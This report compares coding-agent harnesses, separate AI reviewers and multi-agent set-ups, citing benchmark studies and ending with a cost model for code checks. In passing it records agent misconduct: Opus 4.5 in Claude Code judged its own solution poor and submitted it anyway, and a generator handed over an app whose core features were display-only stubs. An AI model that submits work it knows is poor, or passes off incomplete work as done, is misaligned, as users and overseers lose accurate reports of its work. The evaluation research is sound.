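Memorised code could explain some of the differences between models. Three of the Claude models, including Opus 5.5, reproduced 14 to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word. They didn't complete measurably more chains from the projects they had memorised, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out an effect.

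Opus 5.5, the best model in the study, still left plenty of errors for a check to find. It left a third of the chains incomplete, and in 44% of its attempts it missed a request or broke a working test at some point. It failed to complete 16% of the chains in any of its eight attempts.

### The same model in a different harness

Cuadron and Gupta also ran four models in three other harnesses: OpenAI's Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi. They used 58 of the chains and compared each result with the same model's first attempt in the original harness. None of the twelve combinations completed more chains than the original. GPT-5.6 in OpenHands completed the same number, while GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex completed 29 percentage points fewer. Seven of the twelve differences could be due to chance, and the other five were clearly losses. When a model failed a chain in both harnesses, it first failed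 at the same request in about half the cases.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found something similar. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these two commercial harnesses with METR's own general-purpose ones, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, several agents propose each action and others rate the proposals.

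In each comparison, the model had the same token budget in both harnesses. METR resampled the results to see how often each harness would do better. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

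The commercial harnesses may have been at a disadvantage because they are mostly designed for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

A harness can change how many tokens a model uses even when it has little effect on accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. GitHub also compared its Copilot CLI with the model vendors' own harnesses. Each side did better on some benchmarks, by margins that random variation could explain.

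Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It collects public scores on CORE-Bench Hard, 45 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce the results of scientific code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 28.9% in a general-purpose harness from Princeton and 46.7% in Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 went from 37.8% to 62.2%, and Opus 4.5 gained 35.6 points from the same switch. This is a second-hand account of a small benchmark, but the gains are too large to ignore. Opus 4.5 gained nothing measurable from Claude Code in METR's tests, so the benefit must depend on the tasks or on the harness that Claude Code replaces. Perhaps replacing a poor harness helps a model, but improving a decent one adds little.

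None of these experiments isolates the effect of a separate evaluator, because each replaces the whole harness, including its prompts, tools and stopping rules. They do show that a developer shouldn't expect fewer silent errors just from moving to a more elaborate harness.

### Letting a model run its code

Execution and revision made a bigger difference in the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues. The six models did the 17 tasks in two harnesses and also in a single response, without running anything. SimpleAgent is a minimal harness written for the study, and OpenHands has many more tools. The table gives the share of 85 runs that produced a correct program:

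| Model | Single response | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 65.9% | 44.7% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash doubled its score with SimpleAgent. On one task, simulating vibrations in an elastic bar, it went from zero correct programs in five attempts to five out of five. The other models gained between 2 and 11 points, and the smaller gains could be due to chance.

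Even with its large gain, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 13 points below a single response from Opus 5. But Opus 5 costs about 36 times as much per input token and 89 times as much per output token. A developer with a small budget and a reliable way to reject bad programs might prefer several attempts by the cheaper model.

Both harnesses made some results worse. Across the 102 combinations of model and task, SimpleAgent raised the number of correct programs in 41 and lowered it in 12. OpenHands raised it in 31 and lowered it in 18. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five single responses but in none of its OpenHands runs, because each run used up its token budget before submitting anything. GPT-5.6 Luna also fell from five successes to none on a task, although it submitted a program every time. Of the 510 OpenHands runs, 83 ended because they ran out of tokens or time, compared with 9 of the SimpleAgent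 runs.

The study used the same tasks and independent checks throughout, but compute wasn't equal, since a single response is much shorter than a run that may use up to two million tokens. The harnesses also differed in several ways. For example, OpenHands had internet access but SimpleAgent didn't. The gains therefore can't be credited to any one component. Only the later trial with a coder and a tester had a separate evaluator.

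More tools did not reliably produce better programs. For Opus 5, the 85 runs cost $38.54 in SimpleAgent and $74.15 in OpenHands, but the share of correct programs was almost the same.

### One agent or several on the same budget

The strongest evidence for a more elaborate harness at equal compute comes from *EvoMAS* (2026). EvoMAS designs teams of agents by generating many versions and keeping the better ones. To test whether its gains came only from using more tokens, the study gave a single agent a similar or larger budget on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs from real projects. All the set-ups in this table ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

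| Set-up | Tokens (millions) | Bugs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, one run | 2.3 | 33.6% |
| The same agent, restarted until the budget ran out | 29 | 33.6% |
| Ten separate runs, with a model choosing the best | 40 | 37.8% |
| EvoMAS | 29 | 42.7% |

The same model chose among the ten runs and served as EvoMAS's judge, so the comparison follows *PACE*'s rule about sharing the verifier. Restarting a single agent added nothing, while independent attempts helped a little. EvoMAS beat both, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it still led by 7.7 points at a matched budget.

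In the same experiment, one run of a single agent fixed 33.6% of the bugs with the older Sonnet and 70.4% with the newer one, for a similar number of tokens. That is a gain of 37 points, compared with 9 points from EvoMAS at about 12 times the tokens. However, Cuadron and Gupta cite an OpenAI audit that found defects in more than 16% of the benchmark's tasks.

Research outside coding is less favourable to teams. *PACE* combines 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the single agent could take several samples or had a matched budget. The multi-agent systems did about 4 percentage points worse on average, although in one of the studies two multi-agent methods led by 1 to 3 points on a set of difficult exam questions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams equal budgets of reasoning tokens on questions that require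 combining several facts. With models from three families, the single agent consistently matched or beat the teams.

That paper explains the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If one agent reads a document and sends a summary to another, nothing the second agent does to the summary can recover what the first left out. This is a good argument against splitting up a chain of reasoning, but it applies less well to an evaluator. An evaluator that tests the payment endpoint with a slow reply learns something that was never in the generator's messages. But its advantage would come from the test, and a single agent could run the same test if it thought of it.

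### A weaker model with a reviewer

In April 2026 GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to Copilot CLI. It uses a model from a different family than the main agent's and can comment on the plan, the finished code, or new tests before the agent runs them. The main agent decides when to ask for a review, though a user can also request one.

GitHub tested the reviewer on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Claude Opus 4.6 alone. This comparison is useful to a developer choosing between adding a reviewer and upgrading the model, but GitHub doesn't give the three scores, so the gain in points is unknown. It would be about 3 points if Opus led Sonnet by 4, and about 15 if Opus led by 20.

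The only other figures suggest a modest effect. The pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that span at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, and 4.8% higher on the hardest problems. GitHub doesn't say whether these are percentage points.

Its examples are more persuasive. In one, the reviewer noticed that a new scheduler would exit immediately after starting, without running any jobs. In another, a typical silent error, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, so three of four search categories disappeared from every query.

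GitHub sells Copilot and ran the test itself. It doesn't report how many tokens the pair used, how Sonnet 4.6 would have scored with the same extra budget, or how GPT-5.4 scores alone. If GPT-5.4 scores higher than Sonnet 4.6 on these problems, the pair's gain could come simply from adding a better model. The test also didn't include a second Sonnet as the reviewer, so it can't show that using a different model family helps.

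GitHub (2026) has since added a Claude reviewer for GPT sessions and moved the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5.

### What Anthropic removed when the model improved

Rajasekaran's harness had cost $200 to run for one application, the retro game maker, so he tried to simplify it. According to Anthropic, his first attempt removed too much at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, which gave him another reason to expect that some parts were no longer needed.

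Rajasekaran removed the sprints first. They had divided the work into pieces that Opus 4.5 could handle, but Opus 4.6 could work for longer without losing track of the task. He kept the planner, because without it the generator started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator but moved it to the end of the run, after the generator had built the whole application.

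He tested the new version with a one-sentence request for a browser-based digital audio workstation, a program for recording and mixing music. The run took about 4 hours and cost $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints and tested its work before handing it over.

The evaluator still found important gaps. Its first review praised the design but reported that several core features were only for display. For example, the instruments had no controls. After the generator made repairs, the second review still found that the record button was a stub that captured no sound and that users couldn't split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge. The finished program had a working mixer and timeline, and Rajasekaran made a short piece of music with it by instructing its built-in agent.

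The lower cost doesn't show that removing the sprints saved money, since both the application and the model had changed. Rajasekaran also doesn't describe a run of the same request without the evaluator. The reports do show that a generator that had planned and tested its work left out features the specification explicitly required, and that a second agent noticed the omissions. But a single agent told to compare the finished program with the specification might have noticed some of them too.

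### When a check is worth its cost

Rajasekaran concluded from these runs that an evaluator is worth paying for only when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. The build was near that limit for Opus 4.5, so the evaluator found problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could do much of the work reliably alone. On that work the evaluator cost money and found little, but it still helped with the hardest parts.

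This is plausible but hard to act on. A developer can't see the limit, because a silent error looks like success until somebody checks. A stronger model may also make better use of each warning. In Cuadron and Gupta's first attempts, the outside message rescued, on balance, about a tenth of the chains that Opus 4.8 would otherwise have failed and more than a fifth of those that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would have failed, though the stronger models had fewer failures to begin with.

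Whether to check also depends on what an error would cost. None of these studies gives a rule for weighing the two, but a simple one follows from the quantities they measure. For each submission,

$$\text{gain} = p\,d\,r\,L - (1-p)\,f\,R - C$$

The first term is the loss the check prevents, the second is the cost of repairing work that was already correct, and the third is the cost of the check itself.

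| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $p$ | Chance that the submission is wrong | 6% or 3% |
| $d$ | Chance that the evaluator rejects wrong work | 22% |
| $r$ | Chance that the generator then repairs it | 45% |
| $L$ | Loss if the error stays in the code | $100 to $10,000 |
| $f$ | Chance that the evaluator rejects correct work | 7.8% |
| $R$ | Cost of a needless repair | $1, plus 1.7% of $L$ |
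| $C$ | Cost of checking one submission | $2 |

The dollar amounts are invented. The two error rates are roughly those of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, calculated from the share of chains each model finished without a miss or a broken test. The evaluator's rates are those of Opus 5.5 as a reviewer, and the generator repairs and breaks code at the rates GPT-6 Astra showed when continuing the same conversation. $R$ includes 1.7% of $L$ because a needless repair sometimes breaks working code. The repair itself costs little, since it typically took 6 to 8 model calls in that experiment.

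| Loss per error | Gain per check, weaker model (6% wrong) | Gain per check, stronger model (3% wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | –$1.60 | –$1.91 |
| $1,000 | +$2.62 | –$0.39 |
| $10,000 | +$44.86 | +$14.76 |

The check breaks even at a loss of about $440 with the weaker model and $1,230 with the stronger one. Halving the error rate nearly triples the break-even point because the evaluator has fewer errors to find but raises as many false alarms. This supports Rajasekaran's view that a better model makes an evaluator less worthwhile.

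It also shows why checking a strong model's work can still make sense. $L$ is the loss from one faulty submission. A faulty payment handler could charge hundreds of customers twice before anyone noticed, and the refunds, complaints and lost customers could easily cost the shop more than $1,230. A misaligned button on the same site would probably cost almost nothing, so the developer could reasonably check the payment code but not the button.

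A high cost per error justifies a check only if the check prevents more errors than it causes. If GPT-6.1 made the repairs in a fresh conversation, its needless repairs would introduce more errors than its useful repairs fixed at both error rates, so the shop would lose more money by checking as the cost of each error rose.

On the same figures, replacing the weaker model with the stronger one lowers the error rate by 3 percentage points, which saves 3% of $L$ per submission, minus any difference in price. Keeping the weaker model and adding this evaluator saves about 0.5% of $L$, minus the cost of the checks. An evaluator that caught every error and never raised a false alarm would save 2.7%, almost as much as the upgrade. No model reviewer is close to that accuracy, but a script that repeats every payment during a slow reply might be, at least for the double charge.
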